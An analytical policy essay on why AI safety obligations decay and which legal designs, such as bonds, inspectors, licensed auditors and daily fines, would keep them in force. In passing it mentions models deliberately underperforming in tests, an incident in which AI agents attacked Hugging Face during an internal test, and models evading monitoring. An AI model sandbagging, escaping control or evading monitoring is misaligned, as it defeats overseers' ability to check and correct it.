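The EU also postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems days before most of them were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, now have until 2 December 2027. AI built into regulated products such as machinery has until 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

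The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives two main reasons for loosening obligations. The technical standards meant to show companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities and testing arrangements that would check them. These delays had made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers expected. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions.

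The reasons for the delay are fairly good. A small company that guessed how to meet a vague requirement in 2026 might have had to redo the work when the standard appeared, and a duty achieves little if no authority is ready to check it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the EU's own data protection supervisor raised concerns about the delay because AI was changing so quickly, and they asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original dates for some duties. But according to a summary of their joint opinion from ANSPDCP, Romania's data protection authority, even they acknowledged that some of the reasons might be "at least partially objective", while worrying about people's fundamental rights.

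The suggestion to divide the duties makes sense, because a company doesn't need a technical standard to keep records or report a serious accident to an authority. Starting those duties on time would also have given regulators more than a year of evidence about which systems cause problems before the more demanding rules began.

The AI Act exempts most high-risk systems that are already on the market when its duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Delaying the start date therefore probably means that more systems will never have to comply.

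The postponement also rewards the authorities for being late. Companies had no control over the national governments that missed their dates, but a new deadline does not make those governments work faster. The Commission had proposed starting the duties once the standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Lawmakers instead chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan for. If the standards are late again, the same argument for delay can be made in 2027.

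The amendments weakened a duty that was already in force. Since February 2025, the Act had required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Companies now only have to take measures to support that understanding. According to the regulation, a strict duty did not suit every company and burdened small ones. The data protection authorities wanted to keep it. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, says that nothing already in force was rolled back, which is right about the high-risk duties but not about this one. The amendments also strengthened the Act by banning AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

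### Federal attempts to override state laws

In the United States, the main threat to state obligations is pre-emption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban that July.

President Trump then tried to achieve some of this without Congress. In December 2025, he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed officials to identify state laws they considered too burdensome, withhold some broadband funding from states that had them, and draft a federal law to override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so a state law stays in force unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

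As of December 2026, Congress has not overridden the state laws, so SB 53 remains in force and the RAISE Act is still due to take effect in January 2027.

Supporters of pre-emption reasonably complain that a developer releases the same model in every state, so fifty different definitions of an incident would produce a lot of paperwork and little extra safety. But the three states with laws on the most powerful models have largely copied one another, so the worst version of this problem has not happened. The case for pre-emption also depends on what would replace the state laws. A federal statute with similar reporting duties and a regulator to enforce them could be stronger than SB 53, but leaving only the voluntary White House accord would remove the fines and the duty to report incidents.

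A federal law that overrode only AI-specific state statutes would still allow suits like California's against OpenAI, which relies on older laws that apply to every business. A broader federal law might block them.

### When a company writes its own obligation

SB 53 binds a large developer to its own safety framework but lets the developer rewrite it. The developer must publish a justification, but the statute doesn't require the justification to be good, and no official has to approve it.

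Some flexibility is necessary. A company writing a framework in 2023 could not have anticipated what models can do in 2026, and a company that could never remove a promise would make very few. The history of two frameworks that predate SB 53 shows how much can change.

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The first version listed persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change people's beliefs, as a category of severe risk to track. OpenAI removed that category in the revision and said it would address persuasion through other measures, such as rules against using its products for political campaigning. It also added several areas for further research, including whether a model might deliberately underperform in tests.

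The revision also let OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and determine that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are better than none, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. The clause also lets the least careful developer influence how careful OpenAI has to be.

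Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company to pause training more capable models if its safety measures could not keep up. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that unilateral commitment. Anthropic would now consider a delay in much narrower circumstances, when it believed both that it was leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

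Anthropic argued that the world might become less safe if it stopped while less careful companies continued. It also said that tests had proved too imprecise to show clearly when a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that a single company could not provide some of the strongest protections without government help. It replaced the old commitment with a promise to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, get outside review of some of them, and publish a list of safety goals.

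The argument about competitors is serious, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic already knew it had rivals. A promise to pause is mainly useful when pausing would hurt the company. The point about imprecise tests is better evidence that the company learned something, because it could discover the imprecision only by trying the tests. The new reports are easier for outsiders to check than a promise that applies only in a future emergency, though they cannot stop a release.

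SB 53 may not have covered this change. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the California law, and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A company that does this can keep its legally binding promises modest and put the ambitious ones in a document it can change freely. This is not improper, and without the option companies might not make ambitious promises. But a reader who sees both documents on the same website could easily assume that the state can enforce both.

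### How well companies kept earlier promises

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including to test models before release and protect model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company's public disclosures against detailed criteria based on those commitments.

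The average company earned only a little more than half of the available points. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero.

A zero in this study means that a company had not shown publicly that it kept a promise, though it may still have kept it. That matters most for security, since a sensible company does not publish every detail of how it guards its most valuable files. The scoring is fairer for commitments to publish something. The study also covers only one point in time, so it can't show whether companies became less careful.

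Simply counting how many companies have kept a promise avoids some of these problems. After a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies eventually promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. METR found in 2025 that twelve had done so. Whether a framework exists is hard to dispute, but a vague one counts as much as a demanding one.

### Telling learning from surrender

Loosening an obligation is justified when the people responsible have learned that it is unnecessary or badly designed, but not when the danger remains and the duty has merely become inconvenient. Motives are hard to prove, but an outsider can check whether there is new evidence about the danger, whether there is a public record of the decision, and whether another duty covers the same danger.

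| Decision | New evidence about the danger | Public record | Replacement duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA ends the clozapine program, 2025 | Studies covering 20 years of data | Published reasons and advisory meetings | Warnings on the label and a new patient guide |
| Congress exempts the MAX 7 and 10, 2022 | Little; the main change was Boeing's delay | A public law, but a deal that leaders negotiated in private | Two improvements to every MAX |
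| EU postpones high-risk duties, 2026 | None; the evidence concerned readiness to comply | Reasons in the law and a recorded vote | The same duties, 12 or 16 months later |
| OpenAI stops tracking persuasion, 2025 | Little published | A new framework | Rules on how customers may use its products |
| Anthropic drops its commitment to pause, 2026 | Some, about the limits of testing | A new policy with reasons | Regular risk reports and safety goals |

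Clozapine is the only case that clearly passes the tests. The other cases all have a public record, but that is the easiest test to meet because a company or legislature can publish almost any reason. New evidence is much rarer. Evidence about cost is also legitimate, since a rule can be too expensive for the good it does, but it should not be treated as evidence that a product has become safer. It also matters who gathered the evidence. Boeing and the AI developers mostly supplied their own, while the FDA did not rely on clozapine's makers.

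A replacement duty needs a deadline and a way to check compliance. The MAX retrofits have both, and they directly address a fault that contributed to two crashes, so the 2022 deal still improved safety even though it gave up the broader standard. OpenAI's usage rules are a weaker substitute for tracking persuasion because they apply to customers and don't require the company to measure how persuasive its models have become.

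Obligations can be loosened very close to the date they take effect. Congress lifted the cockpit deadline two days after it took effect, and the EU's postponement came six days before the duties would have begun. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protection against some insiders who might steal model weights, about a week before releasing the first model to which it applied that standard. A late change may be reasonable, since an approaching deadline often makes people notice that a rule won't work. But it leaves outsiders almost no time to object, and the company or legislature making the change has usually known about the deadline for years.

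## Which designs would keep AI obligations in force?

Obligations weaken for different reasons, so no single design can protect all of them. For example, a yearly renewal date can help when a regulator has stopped paying attention, but it won't help collect a fine from a bankrupt developer.

| Design | Cause of decay it addresses | Precedent | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission that expires | The regulator turns to newer problems | EU conditional drug authorisations | Refusing renewal gets harder as more people use the product |
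| Long orders | A company quietly drops its promises | The Federal Trade Commission's Facebook order | They bind only companies that have already been in trouble |
| Consequences fixed in advance | Officials hesitate to punish | US bank capital rules | The trigger may come too late, or lawmakers may remove it |
| Money posted beforehand | The company cannot or will not pay | Mine-reclamation bonds | It is hard to know how much to ask for |
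| Inspectors on site | Checking turns into reading reports | US nuclear plants | Inspectors get used to what they see |
| Licensed auditors | The regulator lacks staff and expertise | Financial auditors | The developer pays the auditor |

### Permission that expires

In the EU, a company can get a conditional authorisation to sell a promising drug for a serious illness before it has finished the usual studies. The authorisation lasts one year, and the company must apply to renew it at least six months before it expires and report on the unfinished studies. Once the company completes them, the European Commission can grant an ordinary authorisation, which releases it from the yearly renewals.

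American accelerated approval also gives patients a drug before the evidence is complete, but the approval has no expiry date. If the follow-up trial fails, the FDA has to withdraw the approval, and the company can contest that for years.

The FDA approved Makena in February 2011 to reduce the risk of premature birth, on condition that its owner complete another trial. That trial involved about 1,700 women, and its results came out in 2019. Of the women given Makena, 11.0% gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those given a placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. That October, an advisory committee voted 9 to 7 in favour of withdrawing the drug. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal a year later, but the owner contested it, and the agency made its final decision in April 2023, three and a half years after the vote.

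The European system appears to have a better record. In its first ten years, the authorities granted 30 conditional authorisations and revoked none. Eleven became ordinary authorisations after an average of four years, and companies withdrew two for commercial reasons. But authorities that never refuse renewal may be approving whatever companies submit.

Translarna, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, was a harder case. It received a conditional authorisation in 2014. In September 2023 the EU's expert committee recommended against another renewal because later studies had not confirmed that the drug worked. The Commission asked the committee to reconsider, and did not refuse renewal until March 2025. The drug stayed on sale for those eighteen months because an authorisation remains valid while the Commission considers a renewal.

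That was still less than half the time Makena took, although two drugs are too few to compare the systems. The European company had to ask for permission every year and officials had to answer, so neither could forget the missing evidence. In the United States, the HHS Office of Inspector General found in 2022 that 104 accelerated approvals still had unfinished trials, and that about a third of those had at least one trial past its original completion date.

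Congress reformed accelerated approval in December 2022. The FDA can now require the follow-up trial to be under way before it approves a drug. Companies must report on the trial's progress every 180 days, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. But an approval still continues until the FDA withdraws it.

Requiring developers to renew their permission to operate an AI model every year would make officials review the model every year. It would also let a government threaten a developer it disliked for unrelated reasons, and refusing renewal could cut off hospitals that depend on the model. A narrower rule seems better, under which the developer could keep serving its current models, but its permission to release new ones would expire unless it had met its existing obligations.

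### Long court or agency orders

In 2012, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, issued a 20-year order against Facebook. The FTC had accused the company of telling users that their information would stay private and then sharing it. The order required Facebook to run a privacy program and hire an independent assessor to report on it every two years. If Facebook violated the order, the FTC could seek fines, which it generally can't do for a first deceptive statement.

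The FTC's order against Facebook outlasted a change of government. The agency issued it under President Obama and, in July 2019 under President Trump, announced a $5 billion penalty for violating it. The penalty was about 9% of Facebook's revenue in the previous year, whereas Boeing's 2021 criminal fine was 0.42% of its revenue.

The checks required by the order worked much less well. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users through a quiz app. Facebook's assessor, PwC, concluded that the company's privacy controls were working effectively in the two years to February 2017. Press reports in March 2018 prompted the investigation that led to the penalty.

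The FTC tried to fix this in its 2019 settlement with Facebook. The settlement gave the FTC the power to approve and remove the assessor, and required Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, to certify compliance every quarter, with possible criminal penalties for a false certification. In 2023, the FTC alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had not fully complied with the new order either, which Meta disputed.

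California's suit against OpenAI could end in an order of this type. An order can be much more specific than a statute because a court or agency writes it for one company, and it stays in force without new legislation. But it cannot bind a developer that hasn't yet been accused of anything. Twenty years is a long time in AI, so an order of that length should require the parties to update its technical terms every year or two without reconsidering whether the company is bound.

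### Consequences fixed in advance

When a developer's report is late, the official responsible can keep waiting, because punishing the company takes effort and one missing document rarely seems worth a dispute. A rule that sets the consequence in advance means the official no longer has to decide whether to act.

Under American securities law, a listed company that files a required report late generally loses access to a quick procedure for selling new shares until it has filed on time for a year. An AI law could similarly bar a developer from releasing a new or substantially upgraded model while a required report is overdue. Customers would keep the models they already use, as airlines kept their aircraft when the FAA limited Boeing's production.

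*Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) proposes applying the same idea to a model's abilities. A regulator would define several risk levels through examples of what a model can do, and each level would require particular actions. For example, a developer could not deploy a model that reached the third of four levels unless its safeguards reduced the risk to medium. These requirements would replace promises that a company "may" pause if necessary, though someone would still have to judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

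Bank regulation shows that what triggers a consequence matters as much as the consequence itself. Under a 1991 law, American regulators must restrict a bank's growth and dividends once its capital falls below set levels. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the law had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund. One problem was that a bank's reported capital tends to fall only after the bank is in serious trouble. A late report is a better trigger in this respect because anyone can spot it on the first day, but checking for lateness does not detect errors in reports that arrive on time.

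Severe automatic consequences can also fail politically. The 2022 cockpit deadline would have blocked two aircraft models, and Congress removed it. A small charge that grows with each week of delay gives a company less reason to lobby for an exemption, and the company can stop the charge at any time by sending the report. The charge should be due immediately, unlike Boeing's deferred penalties.

### Money posted beforehand

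Since 1977, American coal companies have had to post a bond before opening a surface mine. If a company fails to restore the land, the state uses the money to do it. The state can return up to 60% of the bond once the company has refilled and reshaped the site, and more once plants are growing. It keeps the rest for at least five years after the company finishes planting, or ten in dry regions, to make sure the land recovers.

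A bond returned in stages is a good model for formal release, because the company has to prove something at each stage to get its money back. It also deals with bankruptcy, because a regulator that already holds the bond does not have to wait with other creditors.

Bonds have often been too small, however. The owner of the Summitville gold mine in Colorado abandoned it in December 1992, leaving a bond of less than $5 million and polluted water that has cost more than $150 million to clean up. Some coal states also accepted "self-bonds", which were little more than a large company's promise that it could afford to pay, so they offered little protection if the company ran out of money. Three of the biggest coal companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with roughly $2 billion of self-bonds outstanding, though they largely replaced them with proper bonds as they came out of bankruptcy.

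A bond to cover daily charges for overdue reports is much easier to set than one to cover an AI catastrophe, which would be impossible to calculate and probably impossible to afford. If the charge is $100,000 a day and the regulator wants a year's cover, the developer posts $36.5 million. At an interest rate of 5%, tying up that sum costs about $1.8 million a year, which is trivial for a leading developer but not for a start-up. The bond could also pay someone to preserve a failed developer's records and model weights, which might otherwise be no one's responsibility.

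### Inspectors on site

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at nuclear plants in the late 1970s. Most sites have at least two. They can enter any part of the plant unannounced, and they normally move on within seven years so they don't grow too close to the staff. Fees from plant owners cover most of the NRC's budget, so Congress saves little by cutting the inspectors.

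An inspector can be on site every day and still not understand what is happening. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel on top of the reactor. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the high-pressure coolant. The GAO concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have prevented this. NRC staff had known about the leaks but had not thought them an urgent danger, and had relied on incomplete information from the plant.

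Most of what inspectors at an AI company would need to see is in software, so they would need accounts on the company's internal systems and the skill to interpret what they found. People with that skill are scarce, and AI companies can pay them far more than a government does.

Cost is a weaker objection. Placing three inspectors at each of ten developers would cost $15 million a year, assuming $500,000 per inspector including overheads. If a monitoring team shrank from twelve people to four, the inspectors could discover it long before any sign of it appeared in a report.

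### Licensed auditors and the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, is the most detailed of the pending American proposals. It followed their June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws.

The bill's heaviest duties would fall on developers that, over the previous three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire an "independent verification organization", an auditor licensed by the Commerce Department. The auditor would examine whether the developer's safety framework was adequate and whether the developer followed it. The review would also cover models used only internally.

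The auditor would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the government and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not ask for changes first. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the auditor would have another seven days to say whether the proposed fixes were enough. If new information made an earlier favourable finding wrong, the auditor would have seven days to tell the government.

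Several other provisions would help obligations last:

- Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce would have to review every report they sent. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that three of the four kinds of incident require no harm. Loss of control of a model is one of them, so OpenAI's July attack on Hugging Face would very probably have counted.
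- Large developers could not operate a frontier model without a current public registration, which they would renew every year and whenever they transferred ownership of a model.
- The GAO would report each year on whether the auditors were still independent of the AI industry.
- Emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model would bind any company that took over the developer, and would usually cover modified versions of the model.

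The yearly registration mainly records the company's names, owners and contacts. A developer would have to register every year, but no official would have to decide whether it had behaved well enough to continue. The specific fine for operating without registration is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, though the Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the rule.

Expiry works the opposite way for emergency orders. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary of Commerce made a new finding that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from orders that officials impose in a panic and then forget. But a busy or reluctant Secretary could also end a restriction by doing nothing, without recording a decision that the danger had passed.

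The bill's coverage could also shrink over time. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models back under the law. The audits cover only developers that meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so a company that spent $20 billion on research and sold nothing would not be audited.

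Financial auditing gives mixed evidence about how well licensing works. In 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. They choose many of the riskier audits, so the average audit is probably better. But financial auditing has settled rules and a century of practice, which AI auditing lacks.

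The FRONTIER bill would give auditors an unusual reason to be strict. An auditor would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. To protect their licences, auditors might recommend every precaution they could think of, which would make it harder to tell which problems were serious. The threat would be weaker if only two or three firms were licensed, because revoking one licence could leave several developers without an auditor.

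The developer would choose its own auditor, which recreates the main problem with auditor independence. The bill does not clearly require a developer to carry out the auditor's recommendations, although the Commerce Department's regulations might. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that the bill lets the developer decide whether to release a dangerous model.

ARI's other main objection is about timing. The bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in the areas it covers, and ARI reads this as taking effect immediately. But the largest developers would have up to a year to hire an auditor after the Commerce Department licensed the first one, and ARI expects the market for auditors to take years to develop. Even the incident reporting system could take six months to set up. If ARI is right, California would lose the power to enforce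 SB 53's reporting duties before anything replaced them. Congress could avoid this gap by overriding each state duty only when the matching federal one began.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's own proposal for federal rules has a similar imbalance because it describes the override of state law much more fully than the assessors and measurements on which the rest of the plan depends. In contrast, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an industry complaint that the June draft's auditing regime was too "aggressive" and required developers to share too much data.

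### The Schatz-Warner bill and other daily fines

In September 2026, Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. Schatz told Grube (2026), in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*, that he wants rules in place before something "horrifying" happens.

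Warner had sponsored a separate bill in July. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), it would require developers to register their most advanced models and give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days before release. The AI Kill Switch Act, described in *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill* from Rep. Lieu's office, has the largest fines of the four bills.

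| Bill | Fine for each day of a breach | One breach lasting a year |
|---|---|---|
| Warner's July bill | At least $100,000 | At least $36.5 million |
| Schatz-Warner | Up to $250,000 | Up to $91 million |
| FRONTIER Act | Up to $1 million | Up to $365 million |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Up to $2 million | Up to $730 million |

The Kill Switch bill would set penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency shutdown order, and the FRONTIER bill penalties of up to $10 million a day.

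Daily fines suit long-term obligations because a breach gets more expensive the longer it lasts, whereas the FDA's REMS fines eventually reach a cap. But most of these figures are maximums, and the FDA and FAA rarely imposed anything close to theirs. Warner's July bill is unusual in setting a minimum, so a court could not reduce the fine to almost nothing, though an official could still decide not to pursue it.

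A permanent board should help when attention moves elsewhere, because its staff would work only on AI obligations. It would still need money from Congress every year, and a president who disliked its work might leave its seats empty.

### Amodei's plan

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Its five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the general pace of development. He suggests that a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes stopping AI development altogether, arguing that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable and that authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first.

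Embedded evaluators are the part most relevant to compliance decay. Amodei wants them to have access similar to an employee's, and says Anthropic has begun working with some. They resemble the nuclear inspectors, except that a company can end a voluntary arrangement when it likes. A statute could remove that choice and let the government appoint the evaluators.

A regulator could easily verify the 60-day waiting period, but it would need a test for what makes one model "much stronger" than another to know when the period started. A developer in a hurry would have reason to argue that its new model was not quite strong enough to qualify.

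The plan has had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic (Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture". Sacks had earlier argued that product liability, rather than a system of official approvals, should discipline AI companies (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability gives developers a reason to prevent injuries and doesn't require inspectors, but without incident reports, a later victim could find it harder to prove what went wrong.

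### Would these rules protect the largest companies?

Some on the left also make the charge of regulatory capture. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, favours regulation but points out that Anthropic is leading the race it wants to slow down and is preparing to go public. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also wants rules, but not ones that Anthropic and OpenAI have written. Amodei had acknowledged the accusation in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and said that Anthropic had advocated regulation anyway.

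A company can benefit from a rule that is still a good idea, so Anthropic's interest in the outcome doesn't settle whether Amodei is right. How each design would affect a smaller competitor is a more useful question. The FRONTIER bill's thresholds exempt start-ups from the licensed audits, so the direct costs would fall mostly on the companies accused of wanting the audits. But a growing company that crossed the top threshold after the system was running would have only 90 days to hire a licensed auditor. If auditors were scarce and established developers had already booked them, the company could break the law without being careless.

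Bonds are riskier for competition because a fixed sum takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. Scaling the bond to revenue would solve most of this problem. On-site inspectors and automatic limits on releases cost a small developer less, if it can file its reports on time.

Influence over the standards may matter more than cost. A leading developer that helps define an "incident" can choose a definition that its own systems already handle well. In September, ARI (2026) published a letter to Senate leaders from groups including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies. The groups asked that the government, not the companies, set binding standards, that audits be mandatory and independent, and that states keep the power to go further. These measures would reduce the companies' influence, though officials would still need technical advice, and much of the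 expertise is inside the companies.

### Redesigning a quarterly incident report

Suppose an agreement says, "The developer will report significant incidents to the regulator every quarter." In the first year, the developer sends long reports and the regulator reads them. By the fifth, the developer has cut its monitoring team and reports "no significant incidents", and the official who used to ask questions has retired. Yet nobody has clearly broken the agreement. A stronger version would specify all six parts of an enforceable obligation and add a test for when the developer is formally released from it.

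A statute should impose the duty, so that the developer can't remove it by revising its safety framework. The duty should begin when the developer first uses the model internally, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. It should have no end date and should last until the developer is formally released from it, even if the developer's revenue falls.

The *named party* is the developer and any company that later acquires the model. Before a sale, the buyer would have to confirm in writing that it accepts the duty and has the complete records, as the buyer of a drug approval must. A named executive would sign each report, and knowingly signing a false one would be a crime.

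To make the duty measurable, the law would require reports by 30 April, 30 July, 30 October and 30 January, each covering the previous calendar quarter. For a model that the developer began using in February 2027, the first report would be due on 30 April 2027. The report would list every loss of control, successful evasion of monitoring, theft of model weights and serious misuse, even if nobody was hurt, with the dates the developer discovered each incident and fixed its cause. The developer would still have to report urgent incidents separately within 72 hours.

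Each report would also state how many requests the developer scanned, how many alerts its systems produced and how many hours people spent investigating those alerts. If reported incidents fell from 40 to 10 while hours of investigation fell from 4,000 to 1,000, the developer found one incident per 100 hours in both periods, and the drop may only reflect less investigation. A report of no incidents would need the same figures.

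Some of the evidence must come from outside the developer. The regulator could use test accounts to stage 20 harmless imitations of serious misuse each quarter, without telling the developer when, and count how many appear in the developer's next report. A fall from 14 caught in one quarter to 8 in a later one could be luck, but a fall from 56 of 80 in one year to 32 of 80 in a later year would almost certainly mean that the developer's detection had got worse. These tests would also discourage the developer from looking less to avoid bad news, since it would then miss more of the staged incidents. The regulator could not safely stage a real loss of control, so inspectors would still need to see internal logs.

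A named office would have ten days to check whether each report is complete and 60 days to answer it in writing. The answer to the April report would arrive by 29 June, a month before the next report is due, which would give the developer time to correct its mistakes. Opioid manufacturers sometimes did not have that time. If the office missed a deadline, a public register would show this automatically and state attorneys general would receive the file. Fees from developers would fund the office, as fees from licensees fund the NRC.

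The consequences would start small and grow without anyone having to decide to punish the developer. The developer would post a $50 million bond, or a smaller one if it had less revenue.

| Days overdue | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 1–7 | The public register marks the report as late |
| 8–30 | The regulator takes $100,000 a day from the bond |
| 31–90 | The charge rises to $500,000 a day, and the developer may not release a new or substantially upgraded model |
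| 91 onwards | The charge and the release limit continue, inspectors visit, and the Attorney General must either go to court or publish reasons for not doing so |

By day 90, the developer would have lost $32.3 million. That is less than a day's revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year, so the limit on new releases would probably matter more. Existing customers would keep their service throughout. A report with missing sections would count as late if the developer did not add them within 14 days of being told they were missing. The regulator could grant an extension for an emergency, such as a cyberattack on the developer's records, but would have to publish it with an end date.

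Good reporting alone should not be enough for formal release, since a developer can report reliably on a model that is still dangerous. After filing eight consecutive reports on time and catching at least 90% of the staged incidents, the developer could apply to report every six months instead. To end the duty entirely, it would have to show that the model no longer poses the risks the reports cover, or that another duty now covers them. Some of the evidence would have to come from a source that neither the developer nor its auditor controls. The regulator would publish the evidence, allow 60 days for objections and then issue a dated decision with reasons. If the regulator made no decision, the duty would continue.

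Quarterly reporting would restart after a change of ownership or a substantial upgrade. If the developer retired a hosted model, it would file a final report a year after the last customer lost access, and preserve the weights and incident records for another five years. A developer of an open-weight model can't retire the copies that other people hold. Its duty would narrow to reporting what it can learn from hosts, users and victims, and the regulator would test downloaded copies itself.
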